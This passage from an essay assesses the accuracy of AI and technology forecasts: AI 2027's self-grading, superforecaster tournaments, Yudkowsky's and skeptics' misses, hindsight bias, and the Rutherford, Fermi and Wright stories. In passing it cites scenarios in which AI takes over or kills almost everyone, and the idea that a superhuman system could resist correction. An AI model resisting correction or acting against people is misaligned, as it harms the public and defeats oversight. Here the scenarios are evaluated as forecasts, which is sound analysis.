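Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two naive rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The tournament compared groups of people, not methods of reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether the superforecasters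 missed the AI results because they relied on base rates.

Forecasters who saw these surprises may have overcorrected. In a survey about 2025, participants predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that its author's entries were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. In 2026, the error on capabilities changed direction again for at least one forecaster. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete already looked too low by early March.

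### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Alexander and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and speed up AI research so much that they far surpass humans at every mental task within about a year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

Kokotajlo already had a good record. In 2021 he described the following five years of AI in a blog post. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post highly but lists some misses. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen.

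The team graded its own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they calculated a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. Some of the items were far apart:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
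- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The real lead among American companies was two months at most.

In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, but the team expected growth in computing power to slow.

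The authors graded their own forecasts, so their scoring choices matter. They averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so here they chose the less flattering method. For the length of programming task that AI can complete, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. The published curve seems the fairer standard, since it is what readers saw.

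Another item, how much AI speeds up AI research, has no direct measurement. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one author explained that this score was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about the absolute size of the speedup, not about how fast it was growing. The score therefore compares two of the team's own estimates.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project revised the pace to 70–90% and used 75% as its working figure. The revision may not mean that AI caught up with the scenario, because the team had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and some predictions about computing power. It also reported two clear misses. A survey measure of public attention to AI had not changed, and the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, a step the scenario placed in mid-2026.

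There are fewer outside checks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post, found that the predictions for August 2025 came true a month late, in September. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees with the scenario that AI agents had made great progress in programming and research while consumers showed little interest in them.

The harshest criticism is about what to measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with OpenAI's internal data on the tasks that AI completes in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or benchmark trends implied. Benchmark tasks need a clear right answer, so they leave out much of what makes real projects difficult. This gap is a serious objection to any forecast that predicts automated research from benchmark scores, though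 the data cover only four months and Anthropic has not released comparable data.

The scenario's year, 2027, was also never quite the team's central forecast. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that it was close to the most likely year, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication. The date from the model behind the scenario was December 2028 for an AI better than the best human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he added time for mistakes he could not identify. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked better than the model's date.

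### Other scorecards

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right forecasts. The predictions from 2025 had the lowest share of full hits, with two out of ten.

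The report's forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every verdict. They point out that many of the predictions were about unusual events, which makes a score of 48% more impressive than it sounds. We can't tell how much more, because nobody recorded what a naive forecast would have given for each event. In the editions up to 2024, forecasts about the AI industry's behaviour scored 75%, while those about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%, based on only four forecasts each. Many of the misses were predictions of things that did happen, but later than forecast. The 2018 edition predicted that Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022.

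Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. An outside assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organization that became MIRI, has done more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI could kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) collected forecasts that count against him. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither had happened by the end of 2010.

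A third example, with no fixed date, comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement whose insights would let an AI rewrite itself and rapidly become more capable without much computing power. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, which have since driven most progress. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

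Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was also only about 20 when he made the first forecast. The list therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate, but it does show that Yudkowsky was very confident at least twice in a causal story that failed.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records mostly made no large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still take his general view seriously. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. Another commenter pointed out that the probabilities affect how valuable it is to prevent other disasters. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic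 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving humanity's future, compared with a 1 in 2 chance if AI is 50% likely to do so. Ngo's defence is a fair reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but not to trust his probability estimates.

### Skeptics' misses and hits

Some skeptics' forecasts about particular tasks have failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His mechanism was that nobody bothers to write down such obvious facts, but he underestimated how much a model can infer from what people do write.

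Caplan, the economist who had criticized Tetlock's questions, gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in January 2023, and it got a D. He bet that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm two months later. Caplan had extrapolated from the weak system then available, which is close to forecasting "no change".

Skeptics did better when they predicted slow practical effects. In March 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus forecast that the year would bring price wars, modest profits, no fix for language models' false statements, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of this held, although OpenAI's o1 models brought a larger advance in mathematics that year than his list suggested. He later called *AI 2027* a work of fiction (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026, citing the Guardian). Nobody can score that verdict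 because it contains no date or number.

A 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, is one of the few direct tests of an economic forecast. METR gave 16 experienced programmers a set of tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. The programmers expected the tools to save 24% of their time, and economists and AI experts expected almost 40%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. People who doubted these forecasts were clearly right, but only about the tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project cites a later METR study that found a speedup of between 4% and 20%. METR considered this estimate too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

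By contrast, AI companies earned about twice what forecasters expected for 2025. Both results can be true because a company can sell a lot of AI before its customers become much more productive. The best-known skeptical forecast for the whole economy can't be scored until 2034. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's work and cut the cost of that work by 14.4%, which would raise productivity by only about 0.66% in total.

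### Catastrophe forecasts

None of these results tests whether advanced AI would kill people. Even Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast doesn't test that kind of claim, because he predicted extinction as a consequence of a technology that never arrived. A successful capability forecast wouldn't settle the matter either, since *AI 2027* could be right about programming and wrong about what goals the systems would have. A commenter on the team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that revenue and benchmark scores get precise grades while nobody can yet measure whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended.

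In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast well in the short run disagreed about the long-run danger, so their accuracy gives little help in judging it. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

More capability forecasts will come due first. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

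## How the cited cases were chosen

Ehrlich's famine forecast and Hinton's advice on radiologists are famous largely because events clearly contradicted them. People have forgotten thousands of duller forecasts from the same years. Lessons drawn from the famous ones suffer from selection bias, because the cases were chosen for how they turned out. Hindsight bias then distorts how people read these cases, because an outcome seems more predictable once it is known.

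### What people think they would have known

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports an experiment that measured hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. For that war, they estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of them the sentence was false.

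Students who read that the British had won gave a British victory a 57% chance on average, compared with 34% among those who weren't told the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the group told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds given to the reported outcome roughly doubled, which would turn a 20% chance into 33%.

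Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Some of this could be reasonable learning. A judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars should raise her estimate after they win a fifth. Fischhoff therefore told a second set of students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. A third set guessed what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

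People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if the students thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks replications, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 result. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an overall effect of 0.12. The entry for the other failure is worded almost identically and may describe the same study. The doubling of the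 odds is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias elsewhere.

Even a modest hindsight bias matters for the table comparing COVID-19, ozone, housing, Hubbert and fusion. Someone who knows that a forecast failed can easily identify the feedback it left out and then believe the forecaster should have seen it.

### Moonshine

People who warn about advanced AI often cite experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses such cases to argue that we should not bet our lives on scientists' confident denials. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) finds that Ord and Yudkowsky use the same three examples: Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright. The AI researcher Stuart Russell also uses the Fermi example.

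In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Ord writes that "the very next morning" the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off others.

The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that Rutherford was talking about reactions triggered by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, which was a hopeless way to produce energy. Europhysics News (2011) also says he was right about single reactions. The calculation is different for a chain reaction. If each reaction sets off half a reaction on average, one reaction leads to a total of two. If each sets off two, the 80th generation contains 2⁸⁰ reactions, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's mechanism was sound for the experiments he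 knew, but it left out a feedback that nobody had yet found.

Rutherford's forecast was also partly self-defeating. According to a footnote in Ord's book, Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard and inspired him to look for a way around it. Ord adds that historians disagree about exactly when Szilard had the idea and how much he had worked out.

Rutherford may not have meant what he said. Ord mentions the possibility that he was hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. That fear is consistent with deliberate deception but doesn't prove it, because someone can fear a weapon and still think it impractical.

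Szilard's own forecast is less famous but more impressive. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes the patent he filed in 1934, which covered a chain reaction driven by uncharged particles, the critical mass it would need and its use in explosives. The British Admiralty agreed in 1936 to keep the patent secret. Most other scientists took little interest for at least five years, partly because the physics was so speculative. Fission, the reaction that made the bomb possible, was not discovered until the end of 1938, so a reasonable observer in 1934 could have dismissed Szilard's forecast because the most important part of its mechanism was missing.

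### A remote possibility

In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Someone asked Fermi what he meant, and he answered "ten percent". The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there, replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Without Fermi's estimate, his forecast looks like a serious failure, because his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

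Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one outcome can't show whether Fermi was badly calibrated or just unlucky. Judging that would require his other forecasts, including those of unlikely events that never happened. The story is better evidence that words such as "remote" mislead people. A listener who took "remote" to mean one in a thousand would have underestimated Fermi's probability a hundredfold.

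### Fifty years, a lifetime or a thousand years

Ord writes that Wilbur Wright predicted powered flight was at least fifty years away, two years before he and his brother Orville achieved it. Wilbur made the prediction in August 1901, after their new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. At least three versions of the prediction exist.

| Version | Where it comes from |
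|---|---|
| Men would not fly for 50 years | Wilbur's speech to a French flying club in 1908 |
| Men would fly, but not within the brothers' lifetime | Wilbur's own written account |
| Men would not fly for a thousand years | Orville's later recollection |

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* compares the last two versions and remarks that phrases tend to grow in retelling. Time magazine prints the thousand-year version as Wilbur's prediction without mentioning the others. The first two versions roughly agree, since Wilbur was 34 and Orville had just turned 30, but both are recollections. Aird suggests that Wilbur may have embellished the story to make the achievement sound greater, misremembered it, or been venting his frustration.

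Wilbur did put another forecast in writing. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to an older engineer and friend, he maintained that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted that two years had passed since French aviators predicted they would surpass the Wrights within three months. Wilbur's five-year forecast is a less interesting story than his fifty-year one, but it is much better documented.

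### Aird's critique and the replies

Aird agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky that people should be wary of experts' confident denials, but thought these cases supported that conclusion less clearly than the two writers implied. Yudkowsky also argued from the fact that most of the world first learned of nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replied that governments had kept the work secret. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president, and most people who worked on the bomb did not know what they were building. The public's surprise therefore reflects wartime secrecy more than experts' forecasting ability.

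Aird also objected that the writers had probably looked for failures or remembered the ones that suited their argument. Without having searched for other stories, Aird speculated that three authors might have used the same doubtful ones because clear ones were hard to find.

Readers disagreed, some strongly. One argued that Rutherford's case is even more alarming if his denial led to the discovery, since he could hardly have foreseen that. Aird partly accepted this. The reader's point is a good argument for humility about forecasts, but a forecast that prompts someone to disprove it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are when nobody reacts to them.

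Another reader called Fermi's 10% a red herring. Fermi, one of the world's best physicists, still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he ran a reactor, so most of the information needed to predict it must have been missing. A third reader thought the average expert prediction of the twentieth century has equally serious flaws. If critics can always find a reason not to count a failure, experts can never be wrong. This argument seems the strongest reply to the complaint that the stories are murky, but it doesn't answer the objection about sampling. A scorer can prevent critics from excusing every failure by deciding which excuses to allow before looking at any results.

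Kokotajlo argued that if there have been only 100 really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% took almost everyone by surprise, regardless of how the examples were chosen. The argument is sound if both cases really were surprises. It gives a minimum rate of surprise for the most important technologies, but doesn't estimate how often experts are wrong about technology in general.

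### What four failures can prove

Bayes' rule makes the sampling problem precise. It says how far evidence should shift someone between two hypotheses:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if A is true})}{P(\text{evidence if B is true})}$$

Suppose that half of all confident expert denials are wrong under hypothesis A, and only 1% are under hypothesis B. If a writer presents four striking failures, how much they favour A depends on how the writer found them.

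| How the writer found four failures | Chance under A | Chance under B | Odds in favour of A multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched 1,000 denials for at least four failures | Almost 100% | 99% | 1.01 |
| Searched 100 denials for at least four failures | Almost 100% | 1.8% | 54 |
| Drew four denials at random, and all had failed | 6.25% | 0.000001% | 6.25 million |

Even experts who are right 99% of the time will be wrong in about ten of 1,000 denials, so a diligent searcher will almost certainly find four failures. After such a search finds four, someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely should give A a probability of 50.3%. If four denials chosen at random all failed, even someone who had given A only one chance in a thousand should become almost certain of it.

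The middle row supports part of Kokotajlo's argument, because cherry-picked failures are informative when the pool they come from is small. But nobody knows how many confident denials experts have made about technology over the past two centuries, and there were surely more than 100. The four cases show that experts can be wrong, which is sometimes all that Ord and Yudkowsky claim, but they can't show that experts are usually wrong.

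The same arithmetic applies to successes. Someone who searches thousands of old predictions for ones that came true will find a few, whatever method the forecasters used.

### Surveys of old warnings

In its 2013 project, MIRI tried to do better than collecting anecdotes. It promised in advance to publish its whole email exchange with Jonah Sinick, so that readers could see which cases he looked at and why he dropped some of them. This lets other people look for selection bias, though it doesn't remove it.

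Carl Shulman, who helped draw up the list of candidate cases, wrote in the discussion of *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013), Sinick's introduction to the project, that many of the cases were known because of their foresight or their impact. He therefore considered the ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless", but thought that systematic differences between them could still be interesting. Sinick thought "meaningless" too strong and said that he was not simply counting. Shulman is right about the ratio, but systematic differences are also doubtful evidence, because the failures and the successes may have become famous for different reasons.

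Besides *The Limits to Growth* and Arrhenius, Sinick studied the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Sinick thought that Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea and had hardly changed his mind as evidence came in. MIRI reports that Sinick set aside Szilard's secret patent because it seemed obvious that anything releasing so much concentrated energy could be a weapon. He also set aside a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, partly because it made many small predictions and few memorable ones, although many small predictions would have helped in measuring accuracy. MIRI said that it could not draw confident conclusions from so few cases.

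AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had acted to address a threat at least ten years ahead, without much feedback or support from other scientists. AI Impacts searched online, asked colleagues and offered a reward for leads. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and rated them on seven criteria, giving the most weight to how early people had acted and how little feedback they had received.

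Szilard's efforts, which AI Impacts had already studied in depth, scored 7.24 out of 10. The highest-scoring new case, warnings about antibiotic resistance, scored 7.11, and the average was 5.6. But the researcher's uncertainty was much larger than the difference between the top two scores, and more than half of the cases could plausibly have scored higher than Szilard's.

The score measures how closely a case resembles present efforts to reduce risks from AI, so a false alarm can score highly. *The Population Bomb* received 5.99, more than the year-2000 problem at 5.76, although the famines Ehrlich predicted never came and the computer fault was real. The survey is therefore more useful as a list of cases to study than as evidence about forecasting. The survey also found that people usually had more feedback than the researcher first expected. People preparing New Orleans for a storm like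 Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could learn from earlier hurricanes.

### Counting hits and misses

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, complained that most arguments on the subject were purely anecdotal. Optimists list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and pessimists list a few that failed badly. He found the historical record hard to study systematically because most long-range forecasts are too vague to check, few give a probability, and there is rarely a naive forecast to compare them with.

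A few people have tried to score large sets of forecasts anyway. Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, checked hundreds of published technology forecasts and found that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. Both results fit explanations that this comparison has to test. But "quantitative" includes simple trend extrapolation, so the first result is not evidence for mechanism-based forecasting in particular.

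Estimates of individual futurists' accuracy vary widely. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, collected predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It could mark 389 of them right or wrong, and 171 (44%) were right. Clarke scored 47%, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group of well-known futurists in 2022 and found that most were right no more than about 10% of the time. He also thought Arb's grading was too generous.

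A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the grader. The inventor Ray Kurzweil credited himself with 86% accuracy, while Luu gave him 7%. They may have counted different predictions, but much of such a wide gap must come from how strictly they read them. If someone predicts that most people will talk to their computers by 2009, a lenient grader can mark it correct because early voice software existed, while a strict one can mark it wrong because people still used keyboards.

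A hit rate is also hard to interpret without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. Heinlein's 32% could be better than Clarke's 47% if Heinlein's predictions were harder. Luu's more useful finding may be that people who knew a field in detail tended to forecast it better than futurists who applied one big idea to everything. This agrees with Tetlock's result for hedgehogs, though Luu's sample was small and he chose it himself.

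### What a sound sample needs

A fair test uses forecasts that someone collected before the outcomes were known. If there are none, it needs a rule for including old forecasts that doesn't depend on how they turned out. For example, a researcher could take every dated prediction about technology published in three magazines between 1990 and 2000. The sample would reflect the kind of people who write for magazines and would leave out undated warnings, but it would include forgotten forecasts, and another researcher could repeat the selection.

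The scoring should then be blind, which takes several people. One rewrites each forecast as a precise question and removes the forecaster's name. Another, who doesn't know the outcome, records whether the forecaster reasoned from a mechanism, a trend or a base rate, and whether the forecast included the main feedbacks. A third finds out what happened. Obscure forecasts are better than famous ones because they are easier to blind. A scorer who reads about a 1968 forecast of mass starvation in India, for example, will probably recognize it as Ehrlich's.

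The sample also has to be large. If 50% of mechanism-based forecasts came true and 40% of the others did, a researcher would need about 385 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Daily weather forecasts easily reach such numbers, as did the political forecasting tournaments, but nobody has close to 385 independent, comparable forecasts of technological catastrophe.

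Even when history offers only one case, researchers can predict evidence they haven't seen. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that before closed archives open, historians write down what they expect the files to contain, how confident they are, and why. Britain's National Archives, for instance, holds back many government documents for 20 years. Historians who disagree could decide together beforehand which documents would count against each of their views. Organizers who had already read newly released files could also run a tournament in which many historians predict the contents.

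The method could help with the Soviet collapse, which Amalrik, Todd and Collins forecast from three different mechanisms. If military overextension was the main cause, records of private meetings should show Soviet leaders worrying about the cost of their empire before they gave up Eastern Europe. Gill and colleagues report that the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth published predictions of this kind about the Soviet retreat before more of the archives opened. Such a test can show that a forecaster was right about the collapse for the wrong reason, but it can't show how often forecasts of collapse succeed.

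## What AI risk proponents and skeptics conclude from the same episodes

People who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone and people who doubt it often cite the same history. Both sides accept that Szilard was right about the atomic bomb and that Ehrlich was wrong about famine. They draw opposite lessons because each side makes its own assumption, often unstated, about how closely AI resembles the earlier case.

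### Szilard's easy call

In 1939 Szilard wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have known that the first test would come six years later. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use this example to distinguish easy calls from hard ones in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Szilard could make the easy call that nuclear weapons were possible and would matter, but not the hard call of when they would arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when dangerous AI will arrive either, but they add that not knowing the date is different from knowing that it is a long way off.

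Recent forecasts support them on the difficulty of predicting dates. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. They moved the date to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that, and Zucker reports a later figure of 2032. Because the forecast moved by 16 years in two years, the 2021 estimate can't have been a good guide to timing.

The comparison with Szilard supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Szilard's easy call was that someone could build the bomb, whereas their claim that "we know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous" is about consequences. Many people later predicted that the bomb would end civilization, and so far it hasn't. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also requires that the consequences of advanced AI be as easy to foresee as its feasibility.

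A skeptic can answer that physicists could measure Szilard's mechanism. By 1939 they could count the neutrons that each split atom released and work out whether a reaction would grow. The closest published argument compares AI with asteroids. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help astronomers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the system.

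This reply also depends on the premise that people should act on a warning only once someone can measure its mechanism. Szilard's history counts against that premise, because he filed his patent more than four years before anyone discovered fission.

Measurements can also give false reassurance. In *Don't Worry*, the existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* report on a French experiment in which a chain reaction in uranium started and then died out. The French team warned that the reaction might die out only under their particular conditions, but most scientists thought the result very likely held in general. Engineers then slowed the neutrons so that more of them would split atoms, and for bombs they used material that fast neutrons can split. A small change could be enough to make the reaction grow instead of dying out. If each neutron leads to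 an average of 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about five after 50 generations, whereas at 1.1 they grow to about 117,000.

Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. Evidence from known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions or if the result would hold even after they changed. This is a good test for skeptics' arguments, but it doesn't show that anyone will overcome AI's present limits. Some limits hold despite centuries of attempts to get around them, as with perpetual motion machines.

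### February 2020

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reached a large audience with his essay *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He opens by asking readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling seemed eccentric. He thinks AI is now at the same stage of something much bigger than the pandemic. His main evidence is his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product.

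Shumer's essay is about jobs, not extinction. He reports that the people building AI expect it to change law, finance, medicine and other fields within one to five years, as it has already changed software. He thinks the capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026, though it will take some time to spread through the economy.

Coogan objects in *AI Is Not Covid* that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve and eventually levelled off, as they had to on a planet with eight billion people. This is correct but would not have helped in February 2020. With a ceiling of a billion cases, Coogan's rough total, a logistic curve stays within 1% of an exponential one until about ten million cases. Starting from ten cases, reaching ten million takes 20 doublings, or about four months at the rate measured in Wuhan.

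Coogan's other objection is better. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially but expects its effects on society to come as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks "all over the place" and time to adjust. He also expects the effects to be uneven. Anyone could catch the virus, but patients still want a human surgeon, and parents won't leave their children with a robot. The slow change in radiology since Hinton's advice supports this view, at least for licensed professions.

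Shumer concedes part of this. He says that legal responsibility in some jobs, and regulation and institutional inertia in some industries, will "buy time". He and Coogan therefore disagree mainly about how much. Shumer's argument depends on AI getting past institutions within a few years, while Coogan's depends on institutions holding it back long enough for people to adapt. Coogan cites a strong month for American hiring, but one month of data isn't enough to tell a slow change from one that has hardly begun.

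In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can do complex work at record speed, but they object to comparing it with a pandemic that killed millions, because AI is a tool that people direct. They argue that fear makes people miss opportunities and leads legislators to restrict the technology. They also think that people's behaviour during COVID-19 was badly calibrated even for a pandemic. These objections concern the harm that alarm can do, and they give little reason to think that Shumer's forecast is wrong, since a warning can be both frightening and accurate.

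People who fear an AI catastrophe take another lesson from the same weeks. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, recalls doctors saying there was "no evidence" the new virus could spread between humans. Nobody had studied the question yet, but the doctors treated the lack of evidence as evidence of safety. He thinks skeptics make the same mistake about AI.

A skeptic can argue from the same example that the doctors would have done better if they had used base rates, because respiratory viruses had spread between people many times before. On this reading, COVID-19 shows the value of a good reference class, which AI catastrophe lacks. Zucker treats the pandemic as an event without much precedent, which would make it evidence that people should take novel dangers seriously before they have proof. If it was one more epidemic, it is evidence only for taking familiar dangers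 seriously.

### Adaptation after The Population Bomb

For skeptics, Ehrlich is the standard example of an expert who was certain of disaster and gave too little weight to people's ability to adapt. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) places *The Population Bomb* in a long series of predicted technological apocalypses. Landau-Taylor writes that food, metals and fuels are far more abundant now than when *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* came out.

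Proponents answer that one failed argument does not refute another. Butterick makes the related point in *The collapse of complex societies* that a reasoned argument from specific human decisions and habits is very different from a prophecy that has no basis. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't separate AI risk from Ehrlich's famine forecasts, which also rested on a reasoned argument, with figures for population growth and harvests. His argument failed because of the responses he discounted.

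Farmers and plant breeders could learn from each bad harvest, and high food prices rewarded them for growing more. To argue that similar feedback could prevent an AI catastrophe, skeptics must assume that AI developers will also get warnings and have time to respond. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes one such feedback, in which companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers don't want a product that ignores instructions.

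Proponents must assume the opposite, that this feedback will stop working when it matters most. Landau-Taylor summarizes Yudkowsky as claiming that researchers must get a superhuman system's goals exactly right on the first try. Customer complaints help only with faults that show up in ordinary use, and some faults might appear only when the system is powerful enough to resist correction. The history of wheat yields is not evidence about whether AI systems will have such faults, because that depends on how the systems work.

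### What a list of false alarms can prove

Skeptics often cite many episodes at once instead of arguing from one. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot considers the predicted AI apocalypse no different from earlier ones and concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide to policy. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* looks back at Norbert Wiener's warnings of the 1950s and 1960s. The article comes from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past panics about new technology.

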